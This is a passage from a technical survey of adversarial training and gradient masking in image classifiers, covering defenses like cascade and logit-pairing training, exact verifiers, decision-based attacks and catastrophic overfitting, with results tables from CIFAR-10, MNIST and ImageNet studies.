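The other was that training only on perturbations with a per-pixel limit gives limited robustness to attackers who are limited in another way. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker changes each one by 0.031, the perturbation's overall length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is about 1.7. An attacker limited only by that length could change two pixel values all the way from 0 to 1, a change the network would never have trained on. This problem persists. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, and the models' worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. The 47% figure therefore applies only to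 attacks under the per-pixel limit.

### Cascade adversarial training

Cascade adversarial training was the other defense in which the auditors found no obfuscated gradients. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, noticed that examples from an iterative attack transfer well between networks trained in the same way. They therefore trained one network, built iterative examples on it, and trained a second network on these along with single-step examples built on the second network. The method resembles ensemble adversarial training, except that the fixed source network is already adversarially trained. They also penalized the second network when its internal features differed between an image and its altered version.

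Cascade training removed much of the gap between white-box and transferred-attack error that single-step training produces. At a budget of 16/255, a network with only single-step training misclassified 4.8% of white-box FGSM examples and 72.1% of the strongest transferred ones, a gap of 67.3 points. The network with cascade training and the feature penalty misclassified 30.9% and 36.1%, a gap of 5.2 points.

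The second network was still not very robust. At a budget of 4/255, it correctly classified 42.5% of iterative FGSM examples, but only 15 of 100 images under a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. The audit also reported 15% at nearly the same budget, so the original claim held again. But a network with plain adversarial training was still 47% accurate at twice that budget.

### A later query attack

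*NATTACK* (Li, Li et al., 2019) retested these defenses with an attack that needs only the target's output probabilities. The attack draws 300 random perturbations around a central one, queries the target with each, and moves the center toward those that most reduce the target's confidence in the correct label. It repeats this up to 600 times. Because the attack averages over a region, it can follow the general trend of a loss made up of flat steps.

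The table shows success rates on images that each network had classified correctly. It also includes the earlier query attack ZOO. The gap is NATTACK's success rate minus that of the audit's white-box method.

| CIFAR-10 network | White-box | ZOO | NATTACK | Black-box gap (points) | Accuracy left by NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Encoding alone | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
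| Encoding and adversarial training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 91.2% | +15.1 | 7.8% |
| Adversarial training alone | 46.9% | 16.9% | 47.9% | +1.0 | 45.5% |

On the plain network, the new attack did only one point better than the white-box attack, similar to the 0.8 points by which Moon and colleagues' query attack had beaten PGD. On the network that combined encoding with adversarial training, it did 15.1 points better, so even BPDA had missed many errors. Adding the encoding therefore lowered accuracy under attack by more than the audit had found, from 45.5% to 7.8%. Li and colleagues' white-box result leaves about 21% accuracy, closer to the audit's 20% figure than to its 30%.

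ZOO failed completely on both encoded networks, which shows that the same masking can defeat both black-box and white-box attacks. ZOO relies on tiny changes in brightness, which rarely alter a thermometer code, so it measures the same zero slope that the backward pass would compute. A tester who tried only ZOO would have found a gap of −76.1 points on the network with the combined defense and might have been reassured.

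Small design choices in the attack also mattered. An earlier query attack, which also estimated its direction from random samples, succeeded against the combined defense on 42.3% of images. Li and colleagues changed how it kept perturbations within the budget, how it represented the image and how it scaled the losses, and its success rate rose to 90.9%.

NATTACK succeeded on 97.7% of the images that a cascade-trained network had classified correctly, which left the network under 2% accuracy at the budget where the audit had reported 15%. This network classified 75.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.5% for the one in Na and colleagues' paper, so they may have been different networks. Even so, of the two defenses the audit had cleared, only plain adversarial training clearly held up.

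### Why the encoding weakened adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues attribute the encoded network's weakness to its training attack. The plain network trained on PGD examples, which come close to the worst case on networks of that kind. The encoding made PGD unusable, so the encoded network trained on LS-PGA examples, which were much weaker. The result resembles the unwanted solution in single-step training:

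$$L(\theta, x_{\text{LS-PGA}}, y) \;\ll\; L(\theta, x_{\text{BPDA}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

Athalye and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other causes, because the two networks differed in both the encoding and the training attack. The encoding might also reduce robustness directly, by letting a slight change in brightness flip an entry between 0 and 1. Training an encoded network on BPDA examples would help separate the two causes. If its robust accuracy came close to 47%, the weak training attack would be the main cause.

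The same thing has happened with other defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defenses and found that combining a defense with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. One of the 13, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Slight changes to the image alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient is useful only over a tiny distance. Its developers had reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. An attack that averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image reduced this to 0.16%.

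In the original evaluation of k-winners-take-all, transfer attacks from an independently trained copy did not reveal the problem. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. Transfer attacks exposed the weakness of thermometer encoding partly because its claimed accuracy of 80% was so high.

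An added component does not necessarily do this damage if it is not used during training. Athalye and colleagues found that combining the image-cleaning defense PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier was no more robust than using the classifier alone, but they did not report that it was weaker. MeanSparse, a later addition, suppresses small variations inside networks that are already adversarially trained. It also does not change the attack used in training, though evaluators still have to check whether it masks gradients.

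## Digit classifiers tested without gradients

The evidence for multi-step training so far comes from attacks, and a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Researchers have also tested digit classifiers with two methods that don't use the model's gradient, so gradient masking cannot affect the results. An exact solver searches every allowed perturbation and either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. A decision-based attack, a kind of query attack, sends altered images to the model and uses only the labels it returns. With exact solvers, researchers confirmed that multi-step training had made digit networks more robust, but decision-based attacks showed that these networks' gradients can be badly misleading under perturbation limits not used in training.

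### The nearest adversarial example

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used a solver called Reluplex to measure the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. Reluplex works on networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network is linear, and standard methods can search it exactly. Reluplex works through these combinations, ruling out many at a time. For a given distance, it either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none. Repeating this with larger and smaller distances gave the distance to the nearest example to within 0.001.

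Reluplex is slow, so the researchers used a tiny network with three layers of 24 units and about 20,000 weights, which reached 97% accuracy. They trained one copy normally and another on multi-step adversarial examples. For each of 10 test images, they searched for the nearest example that a copy would mistake for each of the nine wrong digits, for a total of 90 searches per copy. Reluplex finished 38 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. The table covers the 35 searches that it finished on both, with distance measured as the largest change to any pixel.

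| Network | Average distance, exact | Average distance, gradient attack | Average shortfall of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.039 | 0.042 | 12.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0.165 | 0.180 | 11.2% |

Adversarial training moved the nearest adversarial example 4.2 times farther away on average. The solver ruled out any closer examples for these images, so no future attack can undo this gain on them. The last column shows that Carlini and Wagner's iterative gradient attack came about as close to the true minimum on the trained network as on the ordinary one. If training had mainly masked the gradients, the attack should have fallen much further short on the trained network.

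In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training brought the nearest adversarial example closer, by 12.8% on average. The 35 cases may be unrepresentative. Across all 90 searches, the average distance to the closest example found before time ran out rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3, but many of these distances are not exact.

On some images, the gradient sent the attack in the wrong direction. For one image of a nine, the true nearest adversarial examples on the trained network were 21% to 47% closer than those the attack found. The gradient had initially pointed away from them, and starting from a random nearby point helped little. Carlini, Katz and colleagues saw large gaps like this in many cases, and the similar averages suggest that such gaps are a general weakness of gradient attacks.

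### Exact robust accuracy

Distances for 10 images do not give a robust accuracy. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake computed one for the whole MNIST test set of 10,000 images. Their solver first works out, for a given image and budget, the lowest and highest input $l$ and $u$ that each ReLU unit could receive. If both have the same sign, the unit is always on or always off and needs no further attention. Otherwise, the solver describes the unit's output $y$ for input $z$ with a switch $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

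$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l\,(1-a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces $y = 0$, and setting $a = 1$ forces $y = z$, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly. The solver then looks for an allowed image that satisfies every constraint and gives a wrong label a higher score than the right one. The running time depends mainly on how many units need a switch. In a network with two layers of 200 units, an average of 55 units needed one, and checking an image took under four seconds. In a convolutional network with 4,804 units, 546 did, and checking an image took more than two minutes.

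Both networks had trained on PGD examples. The table gives their error rates at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Network | Without attack | PGD | Found by solver | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 units | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
| Convolutional | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |

For the smaller network, the solver reached a definite result on every image. Of the 10,000 images, 974 are misclassified or have an adversarial example within the budget, and PGD found 903 of them. The true robust accuracy is therefore 90.26%, compared with the 90.97% estimated with PGD. For the convolutional network, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 300 images, so the true error rate is between 4.21% and 7.21%.

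These figures also limit the black-box gap. No transfer or query attack at this budget can make the smaller network misclassify more than 9.74% of images, so the network's error rate under such an attack can exceed its error rate under this PGD attack by at most 0.7 points. For the convolutional network, the limit is 3.1 points.

A budget of 0.1 is a third of the one that Mądry and colleagues used for digits, and PGD misses more errors at larger budgets. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on four networks with the convolutional architecture above. The networks had certified training, which lowers a proven upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of the loss on attacked images. Each network was tested at the budget used to train it, and PGD underestimated the error rate by 0.3 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 1.1 at 0.2, 3.1 at 0.3 and 9.8 at 0.4. PGD mostly missed images whose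 nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could look robust because it has many such images.

Exact solvers can also reveal a large gap between accuracy under PGD and verified accuracy. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks whose units output only two values, like the staircase in the one-pixel example. One digit network, trained for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, had 93.47% accuracy under PGD at the smallest of three test budgets, but the solver could verify only 89.29%. At the largest budget, the figures were 70.68% and 25.45%. The adversarially trained ReLU networks had no gap this large.

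### Certificates for larger networks

For larger networks, researchers usually settle for an incomplete verifier, which replaces the set of outputs the network could produce with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, the image has a certificate, a proof that no allowed perturbation changes its label. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the larger set may have been too large.

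Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, showed how much certified robustness can depend on the verifier. Their digit network had ordinary PGD training, without the penalty on large weights that Tjeng and colleagues had used. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a standard verifier based on linear constraints certified 1% of images, while one that also accounts for how pairs of units vary together certified 88% on the same network. The 1% was therefore due to the weakness of the first verifier. On CIFAR-10, the better verifier raised the certified share from 6% to 40%, but at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Goodfellow, who had co-written the OpenAI post on accidental gradient masking, was a co-author of the paper.

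If a verifier certifies nearly every image that PGD fails to fool, PGD has missed very little. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports such a case for the first 1,000 test digits. On an adversarially trained network, PGD failed on 774 images and the best verifier certified 762, leaving at most 12 that PGD could have missed. With larger budgets, 45 and then 60 images were in doubt. (The smallest budget was 1.0, which cannot be a limit per pixel, since that would allow any image at all.)

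Verification has improved since then but still struggles with adversarially trained networks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) calls α,β-CROWN the leading verifier; it won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2025. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN left 20 of 100 images undecided on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) brought the certified accuracy of four digit networks to within 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points of their accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, but all four had undergone certified training.

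The proofs also assume idealized arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) built a digit network that was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% accurate in 32-bit, and found that leading verifiers did not cover such differences. The network contained a deliberately hidden trigger, so the finding is more a concern for certifying networks from untrusted sources than a reason to doubt the results above.

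### Thresholding filters

No solver has settled the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' own digit network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but its first layer is simple enough to inspect. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only 3 of that layer's 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single nonzero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and outputs zero unless the pixel is brighter than a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give approximate formulas for the version of the network used in the public contest:

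$$z_1 = \max(0,\; 0.6\,(x - 0.3)), \quad z_2 = \max(0,\; 1.34\,(x - 0.3)), \quad z_3 = \max(0,\; 0.86\,(x - 0.7)).$$

Take a black background pixel, with brightness $x = 0$, and make it brighter.

| Brightness | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Slopes of the three filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.3 (edge of budget) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.6, 1.34, 0 |
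| 1 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.6, 1.34, 0.86 |

The loss depends on the pixel almost entirely through these outputs, so its gradient at $x = 0$ is practically zero, as with thermometer encoding.

This zero gradient is accurate for an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3, because the pixel cannot get past the threshold and changing it has no effect. The gradients of white pixels are also accurate, because these pixels stay between 0.7 and 1, where all three filters respond. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so PGD works well on this network within its training budget.

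Gray pixels at the edge of a pen stroke are an exception. An attack can raise a pixel from 0.2 to 0.5, but the gradient at 0.2 is zero. PGD gets a nonzero gradient only if its random start puts the pixel above the threshold, which happens about a third of the time. This may partly explain why random restarts helped so much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and why a gradient-free search slightly outperformed standard PGD.

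The same zero gradient is misleading if the attacker's limit is instead on the perturbation's overall length. With a limit of 1.5, the attacker can turn two background pixels completely white, at a length of about 1.41, and switch on all three filters at both. But the attacker can't use the gradient to choose those two pixels. Random starts don't help either, because a random perturbation of length 1.5, spread over 784 pixels, changes each by only about 0.05.

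Mądry and colleagues could not reproduce the adversarially trained network's robustness by building thresholds into networks by hand. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) had more success with a network that rounds every pixel to black or white. It kept 64% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network and 0% for an undefended one. Much of the gain on MNIST may therefore depend on the images being mostly black and white, unlike color photographs.

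### Decision-based attacks

Mądry and colleagues had also tested their network with PGD under a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They reported good accuracy even at a length of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. Schott and colleagues repeated the test on the released network with attacks that use only the predicted label.

One was the Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then tries small random changes that bring the image closer to the original, keeping only those that leave it misclassified. Schott and colleagues' own Pointwise Attack turns random pixels black or white until the model misclassifies the image, then restores them one by one, keeping each restoration only if the image stays misclassified. Both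 attacks can move individual pixels across a threshold without using the gradient.

The table shows the share of images that each attack caused the networks to misclassify within a length of 1.5.

| Attack | Undefended network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 12% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from queries | 63% | 12% |
| Best transfer attack | 86% | 6% |
| Pointwise Attack | 9% | 29% |
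| Boundary Attack | 79% | 63% |
| All attacks combined | 92% | 65% |

The Boundary Attack did slightly worse than PGD on the undefended network but caused five times as many errors as PGD on the adversarially trained one, a black-box gap of +51 points. The adversarially trained network's median distance to an adversarial example was 4.8 when measured with PGD but 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, barely more than the undefended network's 1.1.

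A transfer test would have missed the problem, because its gap of −6 points looks like a sign of reliable gradients. The source networks had probably spread their perturbations over many pixels, and the thresholds erased most of the changes. Estimating the gradient from queries also failed, since small changes to a dark pixel have no effect on the filters. When the limit was on the number of changed pixels, adversarial training made the network easier to fool. Changing four pixels was typically enough, compared with nine for the undefended network.

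Schott and colleagues concluded that the network had overfitted to the per-pixel limit. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. The sign of masking is that gradient attacks failed to reveal the network's weakness against other perturbations, not the weakness itself. The thresholds explain both this failure and PGD's success under the per-pixel limit. An earlier explanation, that adversarial training makes gradients smaller, would not explain PGD's success.

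### Training under other limits

Tramèr and Boneh retrained the same architecture under different limits and tested each network on 1,000 digits. Besides the per-pixel and length limits, they used a limit of 10 on the total change summed over all pixels. The white-box attack in the table is PGD for the first two limits and a related gradient attack for the third.

| Attack limit | Network | White-box error | Decision-based error | Black-box gap (points) |
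|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per pixel | Undefended | 100.0% | 87.0% | −13.0 |
| 0.3 per pixel | Trained on the per-pixel limit | 8.9% | 1.5% | −7.4 |
| Length 2 | Undefended | 89.0% | 69.0% | −20.0 |
| Length 2 | Trained on the per-pixel limit | 21.9% | 86.0% | +64.1 |
| Length 2 | Trained on the length limit | 25.3% | 18.3% | −7.0 |
| Total change 10 | Undefended | 87.0% | 27.9% | −59.1 |
| Total change 10 | Trained on the per-pixel limit | 33.1% | 85.0% | +51.9 |
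| Total change 10 | Trained on the total-change limit | 21.4% | 8.4% | −13.0 |

The only positive gaps in the table are the large ones for the network trained on the per-pixel limit, under the two limits it was not trained on. It had little real robustness under those limits. With all attacks combined, its accuracy was 11.3% at length 2 and 12.1% at a total change of 10, compared with 8.5% and 12.4% for the undefended network.

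Exact verification and decision-based attacks therefore support different but compatible conclusions about adversarial training. The robustness gain is real within the perturbation limit used in training, where proofs establish it for small networks at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and attacks provide strong evidence for it at 0.3. Beyond that limit, PGD can overestimate a network's robustness.

The length-trained network could also have masked its gradients. Under PGD at length 2, it made more errors than the network trained on the per-pixel limit, so learning that network's thresholds would have lowered its training loss. It did not learn them, and it remained robust against the Boundary Attack. Single-step training can also reach either a robust or a degenerate solution, and networks trained that way often learned the degenerate one.

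Training on all three limits together produced masking. The networks learned thresholds to resist per-pixel attacks, and these thresholds made the gradient attacks used for the other two limits miss errors. When Tramèr and Boneh trained on the most harmful of the three attacks for each image, PGD at length 2 caused 24.3% errors and the Boundary Attack caused 40.3%, which is 16.0 points more. The network classified only 52.4% of images correctly under every attack. Length was one of the limits it had trained for, so training on strong multi-step attacks is not always enough to prevent masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also trained digit networks on several limits and found that those with thresholding filters tended to be the ones vulnerable to decision-based attacks.

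The same test on CIFAR-10 gave no sign of masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, then attacked it under a limit on total change. Their gradient attack produced an error rate of 80.6%, while the gradient-free Pointwise Attack produced only 47.3%. The network was again not robust under a limit it wasn't trained on, but the gradient attack was enough to show this.

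## Fast and modified training that fails through gradient masking

Tramèr and Boneh's digit classifiers developed gradient masking when trained on three perturbation limits at once. Masking can also arise under a single limit if developers speed up adversarial training or change its loss. This happened with fast single-step training, adversarial logit pairing and, under some settings, TRADES, a widely used variant of multi-step training.

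### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, tried to match the robustness of multi-step training with a single step, which takes less computation. They started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget, used a step size of 1.25 times the budget, and clipped any pixel change that exceeded the budget. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ against 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

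| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

The third row shows that single-step training can produce a robust network. Wong and colleagues confirmed this on small digit-classification networks with an exact solver. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the solver verified 96.8% of images as robust after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

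The first and fourth rows show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust early in training, then loses all robustness within one or two passes through the training images (epochs). Stopping just before the collapse preserves some robustness but leaves the network 14 points less accurate on unaltered images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 of 30, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM. So the network first found the robust solution to the single-step objective and later moved to the degenerate one.

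Whether a run collapses depends partly on chance. Wong and colleagues trained ten digit-recognition networks with Tramèr and colleagues' R+FGSM, and the networks' robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. When they used a random start anywhere in the budget and a full-length gradient step, the average was 86.21% and the standard deviation was under one point. The 18.0% that Tramèr and colleagues had reported for this kind of training may therefore have come from an unusually bad run.

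PGD exposed these failures. Neither team ran a transfer attack, and whether it would have exposed them too probably depends on the source model. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with FGSM that had the same symptoms. Adversarial examples from a retrained copy of that network revealed its lack of robustness, but examples from an undefended network did not.

### Gradient alignment

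FGSM finds the worst allowed perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, because the loss is then linear there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random nearby point:

$$A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big].$$

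Each entry of $\eta$ is uniformly random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. $A$, which they call the gradient alignment, is 1 when the two gradients always point the same way and about 0 when they are perpendicular. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. If gradients are nearly perpendicular even at neighboring points, moving to a random point first may not give a single-step attacker a more useful gradient. This could explain why a random step before FGSM failed to reveal the masking in Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network.

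To see how a network loses its alignment, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, which also collapsed. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. On an unaltered image, most of this filter's outputs were negative, so their ReLU units were off. Slight random noise turned nearly half of those units on. Since the gradient passes only through units that are on, the noise changed the gradient's direction almost completely. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find individual filters responsible in deep networks.

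They also disputed why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it makes the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget. But when Andriushchenko and Flammarion forced PGD training examples to move every pixel by the full budget too, robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. At a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues' recipe produces perturbations about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with that shorter step and no randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start. (Both runs used early stopping.)

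If this is right, a random start only postpones the problem to larger budgets. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss:

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \lambda\,(1 - A),$$

where $x'$ is the FGSM example and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives average accuracy over five runs under 50-step PGD with ten random starts, with no early stopping.

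| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both budgets, which is good evidence that misaligned gradients help cause the collapse. It made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, which removes much of FGSM's speed advantage. Two-step training can fail too (fourth row). At 16/255, its results had a standard deviation of 14 points, so probably only some runs collapsed. Adding GradAlign raised the average to 29.80%.

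### Later explanations of the collapse

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looked at the network's weights instead of its gradients. Pan retrained an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network and saved it every 100 batches, along with a running average of its recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, accuracy under PGD stayed at 44–46% throughout.

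Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the collapsed weights $w$:

$$w(\alpha) = \bar{w} + \alpha\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. This suggests that no loss barrier separates the robust solution from the degenerate one, so random variation in training can move the weights from one to the other without the loss pushing them back.

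This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's figures less well. Accuracy under FGSM doubled in their run, which should have lowered the training loss considerably. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which may have hidden part of the drop because it penalizes very confident answers even when they are correct.

Pan's remedy replaces the weights with their running average whenever PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than eight points below its best value. Pan applied this to a new fast method that had collapsed in two of four runs. With the resets, none of four runs collapsed, and accuracy averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. Multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49%. Only one of the four runs triggered a reset, however, so the evidence for the remedy is weak. The remedy also doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because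 there the running average eventually drifts too.

Weak multi-step attacks can also overestimate a collapsed network's robustness. While ten-step PGD was breaking Pan's network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%. Each step was 2/255, so the three-step attack could use at most three quarters of the budget. Wong and colleagues had detected collapses by running five-step PGD on one batch of training images, and a check with fewer steps might have missed them. Even ten steps do not always reveal a collapse. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images although the network was no longer robust on test images.

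Two recent papers describe the collapse by what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share, such as wheels for cars and trucks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns a special response to a trigger pattern in its input. The FGSM perturbation would be the trigger, much as in label leaking. Both accounts are compatible with Pan's, since weight drift could cause both changes.

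The remedies also vary. *SORA* (2026) surveys methods that add noise, adapt the step size or penalize abnormal training examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses the gradient to adapt the type of limit on the training perturbation. This prevented the collapse in every configuration tested, without added noise and with 1.02 times the computation of FGSM training.

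### Adversarial logit pairing

A network's logits are the scores that it turns into probabilities. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, added a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of an image and those of its altered version:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\| f(x_i) - f(\tilde{x}_i) \big\|^2 .$$

$J$ is the usual training loss for a batch of $m$ images, $f$ gives the logits, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered version of image $x_i$. The aim was to make the network represent the two versions alike, instead of only giving them the same label.

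Logit pairing reportedly raised white-box accuracy on ImageNet to 27.9%, from 3.9% with PGD training on a mix of altered and unaltered photographs. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, and had a budget of 16/255 and up to ten steps. The model with logit pairing had 46.7% accuracy under transfer attacks, so its black-box gap was −18.8 points, almost the same as for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The transfer attacks were not obviously weak. Some were built on models with multi-step training, and one of these attacks reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

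Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20, the default in the released code, to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps and the same perturbation budget, the attack made the model output the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. In plots, the loss around individual photographs was bumpier than for an ordinary network and sometimes dipped at the photograph itself, so PGD needed more steps to succeed.

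Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues therefore did not directly refute that figure. The released model was also trained to classify only unaltered photographs, and altered ones entered its training only through the pairing penalty.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested more versions on three datasets. They included clean logit pairing, which makes the logits of two random images similar, and logit squeezing, which keeps all logits small. Both methods come from the original paper, use no adversarial examples in training, and take less compute. They tuned the size and number of PGD steps and used up to 10,000 random starts per image. They also ran SPSA, the query attack that Uesato and colleagues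 had used against PixelDefend. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the black-box gap calculated against both versions of PGD.

| Training method | Default PGD | SPSA | Strongest PGD | Gap to default (points) | Gap to strongest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 44.8% | 4.1% | +17.6 | −40.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 54.1% | 5.0% | +16.5 | −49.1 |
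| PGD training | 95.2% | 92.9% | 88.0% | +2.3 | −4.9 |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 95.7% | 85.7% | +0.9 | −10.0 |

The two low-compute methods had almost no robustness, and their large positive gaps to default PGD correctly indicated this. PGD training also had a small positive gap, although it kept 88.0% accuracy under the strongest attack. Default PGD used one start and 40 small steps, so it missed some errors even on a clearly robust network. The query attack also missed many errors, leaving 44.8% accuracy on a network that PGD reduced to 4.1%. A bumpy loss can make gradients misleading whether they are computed exactly or estimated from queries.

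On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a stronger attack reversed the ranking of two models. Under ten-step targeted PGD, a logit-paired model released by Kannan and colleagues was 31.8% accurate, and a model with ordinary PGD training was 25.5% accurate. With 400 steps and 100 random starts, accuracy fell to 3.6% for the logit-paired model and 16.3% for the PGD-trained model. Adding logit pairing to PGD training raised accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5%. Pairing helped more when added to training on an even mix of altered and unaltered images, where it raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%.

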